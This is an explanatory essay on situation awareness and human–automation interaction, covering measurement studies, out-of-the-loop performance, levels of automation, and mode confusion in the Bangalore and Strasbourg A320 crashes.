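Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried two ways of measuring brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to track oxygen in the brain's blood supply. Of the 35 participants, 29 provided EEG data and 24 provided fNIRS data, including 18 who provided both. They worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which simulates several simultaneous cockpit tasks on a computer, at three levels of difficulty.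 In a fourth condition, they only monitored while automation did the work. The researchers measured SA with SAGAT and workload with a questionnaire.

An EEG index of mental engagement, recorded towards the back of the head, predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty, task performance and individual differences. Many physiological signals reflect how hard a person is working, but this result suggests that the index measures something other than effort. The fNIRS signal predicted task performance but did not correlate with SA. Participants' SA was about half as high when they were monitoring as when they were doing the tasks themselves.

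EEG measures could also distinguish active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy. How impressive this is depends on how much of the data came from each. If all four conditions contributed equally, always guessing "active" would be right 75% of the time, but with equal amounts of active work and monitoring it would be right only half the time. The sample is small, and the researchers used SAGAT as their standard, so any faults in SAGAT also affect the EEG index. The index also measures only general engagement, so an investigator could not use it to determine whether the pilot had noticed the altitude on the panel.

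### From the simulator to the accident report

The objection that SA is circular, and so can't be refuted, is wrong for experiments in which researchers record SA before the outcome and by a different method. A pilot can score badly and still land safely, or score well and crash, so the claim that SA predicts performance can fail, and sometimes it does. *Measuring Situation Awareness* mentions a review of sports studies in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict how well athletes performed.

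Showing that SA causes good performance is harder. Suppose researchers assign pilots at random to an old or a new display, and those with the new one have higher SAGAT scores and make fewer late descents. Because the assignment was random, the researchers can conclude that the display caused both improvements. But the better descents might have come from something other than better SA, such as a prompt that pilots could follow without understanding why. Comparing pilots who used the same display does not isolate the effect of SA either, because those with better SA may be more skilled in general.

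A crew's SA before an accident is not measured directly, because nobody pauses a real flight to question the pilots. Studies have shown that pilots with poor SA tend to make more errors, which makes it plausible that a particular crew had poor SA but does not show that it did. Researchers could use SAGAT to test other pilots in a simulation of the same flight. If most of them also expected the aircraft to descend through 11,000 feet, the fault would probably lie in the display or the training. If almost none did, it would be reasonable to look more closely at the crew.

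Investigators sometimes have evidence of what a crew believed, and in those cases the circularity objection rests on a false premise. If the voice recorder picked up a pilot saying "we'll be through ten thousand in a minute" while the panel showed 11,000, the remark shows that the pilot had a mistaken expectation before the accident. The investigator can then look for the reason, perhaps a mode label that was hard to see or a gap in training. This explanation includes a specific belief, the evidence for it and its likely source. Adding that the crew had "lost SA" would summarise the finding, as Flach allowed, but would not supply another cause. Hindsight can still lead the investigator to pick this remark out of hours of recording and give it too much weight.

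### Can a whole system have SA?

Neville Stanton and colleagues take a different approach, known as distributed SA, in which they study people and machines together and treat SA as a property that emerges from their interaction. In the example, the controller knows about the short cut, the flight management system holds the planned descent path, the panel holds the 11,000-foot limit and the pilot knows the purpose of the flight. None of them has all of this information. An analyst using this approach would trace where each piece of information was, who or what needed it, and why it did not get there.

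*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker from this school, argues that systems, not people, lose SA. It says Dekker rejects the whole concept because he tacitly adopts one version of it, in which SA belongs to the individual and an accident means that a component has broken. On the distributed view, a pilot who never received a piece of information did not lose anything, so there is less reason to blame the pilot.

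Endsley objects that displays and computers hold data but are not aware of it. She also argues that if SA belongs to the system, it would seem enough for the right information to exist somewhere in it, even if the decision maker never sees it. Supporters of the systems view reply that this misreads them, because an emergent property depends on how the parts interact, not on the information stored in them. But system SA is difficult to score. According to the one review in *Measuring Situation Awareness* that covered it, researchers had measured it with SART, which records what individuals report, and with proxies such as eye tracking, which records where they look.

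## Why monitoring automation leaves people out of the loop

Participants in Festa and colleagues' study knew much less about the situation when they only monitored the automation. This may matter little while the automation works, but when it fails, the operator has to take over with whatever they know at that moment. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a Texas Tech University thesis, defines the out-of-the-loop performance problem as operators' reduced ability to do a task by hand after full automation fails.

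In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) writes that operators are slow to detect that something is wrong, and then slow to work out what the system is doing and take control. Suppose an autopilot wrongly starts descending at 2,500 feet a minute. If the pilots need 20 seconds to notice and another 40 to understand what is happening, the aircraft will lose 2,500 feet before anyone corrects it.

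### What might cause it

One proposed cause is the decline in vigilance that Bainbridge described, which occurs even when people are trying hard. Another is complacency, which comes from trusting the machine. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off and relied on an automatic warning to catch such a mistake, but the warning system failed. All but one of the people aboard died.

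Psychologists have tried to measure complacency separately from its effects. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students rated their agreement with 20 statements about automation. Students whose answers suggested a tendency to complacency were worse at catching the automation's failures. But they were also worse at a manual tracking task, and scores on the complacency scale correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as missing road signs. The scale may therefore partly measure general inattention.

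Operators also look away because they have other work. In the incident reports Jones and Endsley examined, pilots who failed to monitor something had most often been distracted by another task. Endsley therefore says that losing SA can be intentional. A pilot who leaves the autopilot alone for a minute to deal with a faulty warning light may be making a sensible choice, but will still be out of the loop if the autopilot fails during that minute.

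Poor feedback can leave even an attentive operator uninformed. Kaber and Endsley mention a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for an engine that was gradually losing power. The aircraft kept flying normally, so the pilots did not know about the power loss until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control.

Another explanation is what Endsley calls a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who controls a process has to predict what each action will do and then sees whether the prediction was right, while one who only monitors it can read the same numbers without predicting anything. The difference resembles the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

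The last proposed cause is the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described. Skill fades over weeks or months, whereas the other causes can act within minutes. An operator who has lost skill can still be aware of the situation, and so know exactly what is wrong with the aircraft but fly it badly.

### When the expert system failed

Endsley and Kiris tried to separate these causes in an experiment published in 1995. Students made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The experiment compared five arrangements:

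- The participant decided alone.
- The expert system made recommendations and the participant decided.
- The expert system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
- The expert system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The expert system did everything and the participant watched.

After participants had worked this way for some time, the expert system failed and they had to decide without it. Those who had been using automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand all along, and they had lower situation awareness (SA). Both effects were worst under full automation. The automation users could report the basic facts (Level 1 SA) about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task (Level 2, comprehension).

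This pattern led Endsley and Kiris to favour passive processing over other possible causes. If participants had stopped paying attention, they should have missed basic facts, but they did not. Poorer feedback was an unlikely explanation because the automated conditions did not hide information, and the laboratory session was too short for skills to decay.

The reasoning is sound for this experiment but relies on ruling out other explanations, since nobody observed the processing itself. The experiment is also weak evidence of how common complacency is elsewhere, because the participants had only one task and nothing else to look at. A pilot who is also talking to a controller and reprogramming a route has more reason to stop checking, and may then lose Level 1 awareness as well.

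### Which part of the job to automate

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber next tested whether it matters which part of a task the computer takes over. They divided control into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then created ten levels of automation by assigning these functions to a person, a computer or both. Kaber and Endsley's paper on out-of-the-loop problems describes in detail what appears to be the same study.

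| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
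| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The last two levels differ in that the person still shares the monitoring at level 9 but not at level 10. Level 9 is called "supervisory control", a term that usually has a broader meaning.

Thirty university students played a simulation in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the student or the automation had to choose which to eliminate first. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other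 two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, apparently because working out options together took more time than it saved.

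When the automation failed, however, students recovered better if they had been carrying out their choices themselves, one box at a time. They took longer to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes, after levels 3 and 8, where they had queued boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on later boxes and so were slow to respond to what was on the screen.

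As in the 1995 experiment, only the comprehension part of SA differed between levels of automation, but this time it was better when the computer helped select options or selected them alone (levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than at any other level, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students at these levels had more time to understand the situation because they had less to do. So passive processing can't be harmful in every task. In this game everything relevant was on the screen and a spectator could see the priorities at a glance, whereas someone taking over an airliner may need to know what the crew programmed an hour ago.

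At level 8, students understood the task comparatively well but still recovered badly, which is hard to explain if loss of SA causes poor recovery. The experimenters measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so the students' awareness at the moment of a failure may have been worse than their answers suggest. A person can also understand a situation in general but be attending to the wrong part of it when the machine stops.

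### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley drew a general claim from several decades of such research. As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when needed. She calls this the automation conundrum. It can be written as an argument in four steps:

1. When automation does more and fails less, operators monitor it less closely and take less part in the task.
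2. They therefore know less about the situation.
3. They are therefore worse at taking over.
4. So performance and safety suffer wherever the system still depends on a person to step in.

The first step combines how much the automation does with how often it fails, and researchers usually vary only one of these. Kaber and Endsley say that complacency usually arises with highly reliable automation, because people easily become confident in a machine that has always worked. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could let automation sort characters into letters and numbers while they did another task. A third of the pilots kept using it throughout a period in which it was failing, which is some evidence of over-reliance. People don't always use automation when it is available, though. In the version with students, only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when the workload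 was high.

Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behavior. The two often correlate only weakly. Operators may ignore a machine they trust because they enjoy doing the work, or use one they distrust because the company requires it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor test of the first step, and researchers need to record how often operators check the automation.

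The second step has mixed support. Festa and colleagues' result and the 1995 experiment agree with it, but the experiment with the boxes contradicts it. For the third step, low SA and slow decisions occurred together in the 1995 experiment, but the students at level 8 had only one of the two. Single experiments with a few dozen students can differ for many reasons, so it helps to look at a larger set of experiments.

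### The higher the tree

More automation should help operators more while it works and leave them in more trouble when it fails. Wickens calls this expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. He tested it with Linda Onnasch, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey in a meta-analysis first published in 2013.

One method for comparing how automated systems are divides their work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, automation might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The machine can also have more or less authority within each stage. For example, it might list several treatments, recommend one, or start one unless the doctor objects. A system has a higher degree of automation if it handles later stages, has more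 authority within a stage, or both. The method cannot show that one system is twice as automated as another, and it cannot rank two systems if one has more authority and the other handles later stages.

The researchers found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every step of automation, −1 if it falls with every step and 0 if there is no relation. They then averaged the correlations.

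| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these. Manual performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine studies, showed practically no relation in three and improved modestly in one. SA fell in five studies, showed no relation in four and rose in two. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. With two-tailed tests, neither the fall in SA nor the fall in manual performance would have reached the usual threshold for significance.

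The SA figure is also poor evidence that low SA causes operators' errors. Alongside SAGAT scores and self-ratings, the researchers counted errors, such as following wrong advice from a machine, as signs of low SA. Critics of SA object to this kind of inference from outcome to awareness.

Onnasch and her colleagues also looked for the level of automation at which these problems begin. They selected the six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. Moving from the first to the second had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a failure. They concluded that operators become much more vulnerable once automation selects the action, and suggested that operators stay aware of the situation by making the choice themselves. This idea is plausible and is probably the most quoted result of the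 meta-analysis. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by Onnasch, Manzey and Reichenbach, because the other four did not test a return to manual control. Two such closely related studies are not enough to establish the boundary, though it may be real.

### Does it happen to professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have spent some twenty years studying operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, and they doubt that any of this applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One of these four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The other three tested military personnel with partly relevant experience, air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

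Jamieson and Skraaning set out the results of these four experiments and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Across the five experiments, normal performance improved with automation in one, declined in one and showed no relation in three. SA did not decline in any of the four that measured it, and it rose in the nuclear simulator, with a large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack pattern may help designers of simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They found little sign of it in complex work, and they think this is because many devices interact there in ways that no single scale of automation captures.

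Their criticism is fair for the SA findings but weaker against the central claim, which is about what happens after a failure. Only one of the five experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, tested a return to manual control. It found no relation with the degree of automation, but one result cannot settle the question either way. A zero in these tables means only that no difference was statistically significant. Controllers and nuclear operators are hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect.

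In the experiment with airline pilots, Sarter and Schroeder provided a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists the experiment only as a case in which automation helped. But Onnasch and her colleagues cite it as an example of the trade-off, because the pilots, despite their expertise, did worse when the aid was wrong. The table omits this drop in performance because the aid gave bad advice instead of breaking down, so the pilots never had to return to manual control.

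Experience does not seem to protect people who dock spacecraft from the harmful effects of automation. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking* that automation can harm the functioning of highly experienced operators, and that it affects docking through their workload and situation awareness.

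Laboratory studies of simple tasks support the lumberjack pattern reasonably well, and there are hints of it among professionals. The evidence does not justify using the average correlations to predict what will happen in a control room.

### Fewer failures, fewer recoveries

Even if the first three steps of the conundrum are right, they are not enough to establish the fourth. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) quotes Endsley's conclusion that the conundrum "will undermine performance and safety in many applications" as long as success depends on human oversight and intervention. Whether a system becomes more dangerous overall depends on both how often it fails and how often people recover. The following invented numbers show how the two combine.

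| | Less automated system | More automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours | 100 | 10 |
| Share from which operators recover | 95% | 70% |
| Failures without recovery per million hours | 5 | 3 |

Operators of the more automated system are six times as likely to fail at a takeover (30% against 5%), but the system has fewer accidents because it fails a tenth as often. With 10 failures per million hours instead of 100, it has 3 accidents instead of 5. If it failed more than about 17 times per million hours, it would have more accidents than the less automated system. In general, automation reduces accidents only if it reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than it increases the chance that a takeover is unsuccessful.

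The severity of the accidents matters too. Communications of the ACM, discussing a 2009 collision between two underground trains in Washington that killed nine people, notes that more complex automation may make accidents rarer but failures more severe. If each accident with the more automated system did twice the damage, its three accidents would do as much damage as six with the less automated system, and the less automated system would be the better choice.

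A more certain consequence of the conundrum is that engineers can underestimate risk. Suppose a designer knows that operators recover from 95% of failures on the old system and assumes they will do the same on the new one. The designer will predict 0.5 accidents per million hours. The true figure in the example is 3, six times as many, though the new system is still safer than the old one.

By the same numbers, operators get little experience of failure. Over a 20,000-hour career, an operator would meet two failures on average with the less automated system and 0.2 with the more automated one. If failures occur at random, about four in five operators of the more automated system would retire without having seen any. Wickens calls such failures black swans, meaning they are so rare that users do not consider that one could happen to them.

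### Leaving the operator something to do

Kaber and Endsley recommend an intermediate level of automation, in which designers divide the work so that the operator stays involved. The 1995 experiment supports their recommendation, because participants who shared decisions with the expert system lost less SA than those who only watched.

However, "intermediate" covers very different arrangements. In the experiment with the boxes, levels 2 and 5 both lie between manual control and full automation, but students did very well at level 2 and worse at level 5, where they and the computer generated options together. The more specific and useful result is that students who had still done some of the implementation themselves recovered better.

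Onnasch and her colleagues reject the idea that an intermediate level of automation is best. In their data, each additional step of automation tended to bring both more benefit and more risk. They recommend keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern. Endsley and Kaber's results support involving operators in carrying out actions but give less support to involving them in choosing, because the students' comprehension improved when the computer made the selection. Wickens says there is "no free lunch" in lowering the degree of automation, because doing so also reduces the benefit that operators get while the machine works. In the invented example, a company that kept the less automated system to protect its operators' skills would have five accidents instead of three.

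*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation, tested whether alternating manual and automatic periods gives the benefits of both. It studied 30 people at five levels of automation and varied the share of time under automatic control from none to all. The schedule had little effect on SA and performance compared with the level of automation, though it did change how hard people found the work. This is evidence against alternation as a quick way to restore awareness, but it doesn't refute Bainbridge's proposal of a manual period in every shift, which was meant to preserve skill over months.

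Some industries have had trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the American aviation regulator on airlines that had defined a strict hierarchy of levels for their pilots. Several abandoned it after using it, because pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttles and flight management system on and off in many combinations that do not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker described the levels and asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

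Wickens proposes two remedies that do not require less automation. One is to show operators more of what the machine is doing and why. The other is to let trainees experience a failure before they meet one at work. If this training raised recovery in the example from 70% to 80%, accidents would fall from three to two per million hours and the company would keep all the benefits of the automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so the lumberjack effect they found is the effect on people without it.

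## Modes, mode errors and changes the operator did not command

Researchers who study how people take over from automation usually make the automation fail. Sarter and Woods were interested in a different problem, in which the automation works as designed but is not in the mode the operator thinks it is in.

### One key with two effects

Some text editors have one mode for typing and another for commands. In typing mode the D key types a letter, and in command mode it deletes text. A writer who forgets the editor is in command mode can delete a line while trying to type a word. This is a mode error: an action that would be right in one mode, carried out while the machine is in another. The psychologist Donald Norman described such errors in 1981. He later advised designers, ironically, to "change the rules" from one mode to the next if they wanted to produce more errors.

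A mode error requires both a machine on which the same input has different effects in different modes and a person who has lost track of the current mode. For example, a writer could not make a mode error with the D key if it always typed a letter, or if the writer always knew the mode.

Norman classified mode errors as slips, in which someone intends the right thing but does another. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, consider this only partly right. The writer meant to press D and did, but was mistaken about the state of the editor. Telling people to act more carefully is therefore a poor remedy.

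Many household devices make that belief hard to keep up to date. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a remote control that operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone watching a film answers the phone and presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the last device they selected was the video recorder. They have to press "TV" first. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the user has to remember which mode it is in.

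Mode errors on such devices are usually cheap. The user sees the result at once and can often undo it.

### When the machine acts by itself

In their 1995 essay *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, Sarter and Woods argued that Norman's concept was too narrow for supervisory control. An early autopilot had a few modes and showed the active one in a single place. A modern airliner has separate modes for pitch, roll and thrust, all active at once, with labels and settings spread over several displays.

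These modes also affect each other. On the Airbus A320, the computer can manage the descent only while it is also following the programmed route, according to *Airbus A320-231*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. If a pilot turns the aircraft to a heading chosen on the panel, it will therefore descend to the altitude set on the panel without levelling off at any intermediate altitudes in the program.

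The consequences of an error take longer to appear in a cockpit than at a keyboard. A typist sees the wrong letter in a fraction of a second, but the crew with the outdated cruise altitude learned of their mistake only when the aircraft failed to descend. Two pilots can also give instructions to the same system, so each has to know what the other has entered.

The largest difference is that the automation can change mode without a direct and immediate instruction from the operator. This can happen when the aircraft reaches a target, as when it levels off at a selected altitude, or when a protection system steps in to keep the aircraft out of a dangerous condition. The pilot may have set up the change many minutes earlier by entering the target, or may not have known that it was possible.

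Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from single wrong actions to mode awareness, the operator's ability to track which modes are active and anticipate what the automation will do next. Mode confusion occurs when this awareness fails, and an operator can name the mode correctly and still be confused about what it does.

A text editor does nothing until its user acts, so a mode error on it is always an error of commission, a wrong action. An autopilot keeps flying the aircraft, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode can also err by doing nothing, which Sarter and Woods call an error of omission. This kind of error is harder to catch because the pilot has no action of their own to check. At Bangalore in 1990, both kinds probably occurred within half a minute.

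### The routes into OPEN DESCENT

The A320 has a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft controls its speed by lowering its nose to go faster and raising it to slow down. The mode is useful for descending from cruising altitude but dangerous close to the ground, where the pilot needs engine power to hold both the speed and the path to the runway. Sarter and Woods list three ways the aircraft can enter the mode, shown here with one similar action that does not trigger it.

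| State of the automation | Pilot's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | Dials a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob | OPEN DESCENT |
| EXPEDITE, a mode for changing altitude quickly | Pulls the speed knob | OPEN DESCENT |
| Altitude capture, the phase just before levelling off | Dials a lower altitude | OPEN DESCENT |
| Vertical speed mode | Dials a lower altitude | New target, same mode |

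The last two rows work like the text editor example. The pilot makes the same movement, but its effect depends on whether the aircraft is in altitude capture, which begins without a command. In a later account by the same group, Woods and colleagues list at least five ways a mode can change, including through protections against flying too fast.

Sarter and Woods say that altitude capture begins within 200 feet of the target. But in the FAA's account of the Bangalore flight, the aircraft began to capture 4,600 feet as it passed about 5,000 feet, about 400 feet above the target. A pilot who had learned the 200-foot figure could therefore enter the capture phase sooner than expected.

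### The crash at Bangalore

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 hit a golf course about 2,800 feet short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the inquiry found no fault in the aircraft.

The pilot in the left seat was being assessed for promotion to captain. He had disconnected the autopilot and was flying by hand towards a runway he could see, while a check pilot beside him worked the panel. The automatic throttles and flight directors were still on. The flight directors put bars on each pilot's main display to show how to pitch and bank to follow the active mode.

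Thirty-eight seconds before impact, at about 600 feet above the ground, the automation began to capture an altitude. Investigators thought the altitude was 3,300 feet above sea level, which the check pilot had probably set earlier. Three seconds later the pilot flying asked for a descent rate of 700 feet a minute, and at about that moment the throttles left the mode that holds speed. The automation was now in OPEN DESCENT, with the engines going to idle.

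The pilot flying kept aiming for the runway instead of lowering the nose to maintain speed. The speed fell from 136 knots to 125, below the target of 132. Then, 24 seconds before impact, the check pilot remarked that they had been in idle open descent "all this time".

The pilots could have recovered quickly by pushing the thrust levers forward or by switching off both flight directors, which would have made the throttles hold the target speed again. The pilot flying switched off only his own. The bars disappeared from his display, but the engines stayed at idle because the other flight director was still on. Six seconds later the check pilot pointed out that his own was still on, but neither pilot mentioned the speed. Seven seconds before impact, at 106 knots, the pilot flying said that they were going down and pushed the levers forward. A low-speed protection had just automatically commanded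 full thrust, but the engines need about eight seconds to reach full thrust from idle.

### What the inquiry could establish

*Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (Bhat, 1990), which gives the findings of a court of inquiry under an Indian judge, concluded that nobody could identify why OPEN DESCENT had engaged. The flight recorder did not store the altitude set on the panel. However, the Indian government, whose decisions appear with the report, thought the check pilot had most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical speed knob, and so had selected an altitude of 700 feet instead of a descent of 700 feet a minute.

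The court had discussed that possibility itself, and recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that turns up and down so that pilots would not confuse the two controls. It also considered other possibilities, including that the check pilot had started to dial 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, then realised that this would make the aircraft climb and flicked the knob back too far.

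Either explanation fits the third route in the table, so Sarter and Woods's account of how the mode engaged is probably right, although they state it with more confidence than the court did. Turning the wrong knob would be an ordinary slip, but altitude capture would have made it much more serious. In vertical speed mode, which the aircraft had left three seconds earlier, the same slip would have changed the target without affecting the engines.

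Two other parts of their account do not match the record. They say the crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, but the check pilot can be heard naming it on the voice recorder 24 seconds before impact. They also say the automation used an excessive rate of descent to maintain speed. No autopilot was flying the aircraft, and it did not maintain its speed. Its recorded descent rate was between 600 and 1,000 feet a minute for most of the last half-minute, and a normal three-degree approach at 132 knots needs about 700. It hit the ground because it had lost too much speed. Woods and colleagues are closer to the record when they say the flight director bars were commanding the pilot to fly below the proper path, but the pilot flying does not seem to have followed them.

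The corrections change what the crash is evidence for. An unnoticed mode change explains at most the first 11 seconds. For the remaining 24 seconds, at least one pilot knew the name of the mode, but the crew did not act on its effect on their speed, and the pilot flying may not have realised that switching off one flight director was not enough. The inquiry does not settle whether the check pilot tried to switch off the other. It found that somebody probably pressed the button without effect, but according to a passage in the FAA's account, the check pilot would have noticed this and remarked on it.

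Bhat blamed the crash on "what the pilots did not do" in 25 seconds, which is an error of omission in Sarter and Woods's sense. The court thought the pilots should have reached for the thrust levers instead of looking for the cause of the mode. The advice is sound but easier to give with the recorder's speed trace available.

### Two threes near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud, with 96 people aboard according to BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* describes how the crew had prepared to land in one direction but accepted the opposite runway to avoid a delay, by which time they were very close to the start of the new approach. Soon afterwards the aircraft began a very steep descent and flew into a mountain, killing 87 people.

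On the A320, pilots used the same knob and small window to set either a descent rate or a descent angle, depending on the mode. The planned angle was 3.3 degrees, but in vertical speed mode the same two digits meant 3,300 feet a minute.

The difference depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground. At 140 knots it covers about 14,180 feet a minute. The descent rate for a given angle is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

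- For an angle of 3.3 degrees, the tangent is 0.0577, so the aircraft descends at about 820 feet a minute.
- For a rate of 3,300 feet a minute, the tangent is 3,300 ÷ 14,180, or 0.233, so the angle is about 13 degrees.

One setting is therefore four times as steep as the other. According to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a page by RVS, a computing research group in Bielefeld, the aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet and crashed two miles later at 2,620 feet, where it should still have been at about 4,300. At the full rate, that descent takes only 43 seconds. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, according to *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* in the Aviation Safety Network's online accident database.

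The database states the mix-up of modes as a fact. The French inquiry did not. It published the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), and RVS notes that it reached no definitive account of how the descent rate came about. Adenot and Nehme, in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, a set of course slides and so a weaker source, list three main hypotheses:

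- The captain forgot to change from vertical speed to angle mode, and dialled 3.3.
- The captain meant to stay in vertical speed mode, but dialled 3.3 from habit because it was the figure in his briefing.
- The captain did try to change the mode, but still did not get the descent he wanted.

Only forgetting the mode fits Norman's description of a mode error, in which the person loses track of the mode. A captain who dialled the figure from habit might have named the active mode correctly if asked. In the remaining case, he would have been wrong about the mode because his attempt to change it had failed. Woods and colleagues are rightly cautious in writing that the error "in part, may have been of this form".

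The Commission of Investigation made recommendations about possible causes as well as demonstrated ones, because it preferred to err on the side of safety. Within a month of the crash, it had approved a warning to airlines about the risk of confusing the two modes. In its report, it asked for the panel to show the descent rate in a form that nobody could mistake for an angle, and for the target to appear on the pilots' main display too. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, because a window reading "3300" would have given the captain a chance to notice the problem under any of the three hypotheses.

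### Searching for confusion on paper

Engineers can look for such traps before anyone uses the machine. They draw its modes as a state diagram, with a box for each state and an arrow for each event that moves the machine from one state to another. Then they draw a second diagram of how the operator thinks the machine works, and trace the same events through both to find any point where the machine would do something the operator doesn't expect.

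Asaf Degani and Andre report that Degani was driving on a motorway one rainy night when he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down for a curve that led into a busy junction. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the junction, which happened to be empty.

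The following table puts the two diagrams side by side.

| Event | Cruise control | Driver's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets 40 mph | Holding 40 | Holding 40 |
| Driver accelerates to 60 | Engaged but overridden | Off or idle, driver in control |
| Driver lifts his foot | Engaged but overridden | Off or idle, car slowing |
| Speed falls to 40 | Holding 40 | Off or idle, car still slowing |

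The diagrams differ from the second row on, but for ten miles both predict that the car will follow the pedal. Their predictions differ only in the last row. A useful search therefore has to compare the car's predicted behaviour as well as the state names.

Andre and Degani's own analysis is stricter because it assumes a driver who understands the cruise control perfectly but has to rely on what the controls show instead of on memory. The controls look the same whether the system is on with no speed set or engaged and overridden. After lifting a foot from the pedal, this driver cannot tell whether the car will keep slowing or resume at 40. Better training would not help, because the dashboard does not show which state the system is in.

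The same comparison works for the A320. Suppose a pilot believes that turning the altitude knob only changes the target, and that pulling the knob changes the mode. A search that starts in vertical speed mode finds a disagreement after two events, when the aircraft enters altitude capture and the pilot then dials a lower altitude. In the pilot's diagram the throttles are still holding speed, but in the machine's diagram the engines are at idle.

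Nobody could do this by hand for a whole flight management system, because just twenty on/off settings give more than a million combinations. The computer scientist John Rushby used a model checker, a program that works through every state a design can reach, to compare an autopilot with a simple version of a pilot's mental model. Degani and Michael Heymann compared how the machine behaves with how its displays and manuals describe it to the user. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues searched software specifications for features that tend to confuse operators, including uncommanded mode changes.

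A complete search can find a rare sequence that test pilots would never happen to fly, and it gives engineers the exact steps. But its results depend on the accuracy of the diagrams. Someone has to write down what operators believe, and operators differ. An engineer who assumed that every A320 pilot understood altitude capture would have found nothing wrong. The method also does not show how often a sequence will occur or whether the operator will notice in time. Andre and Degani assume a driver without memory, which is a worst case, so their analysis will also flag designs that most people manage without trouble.

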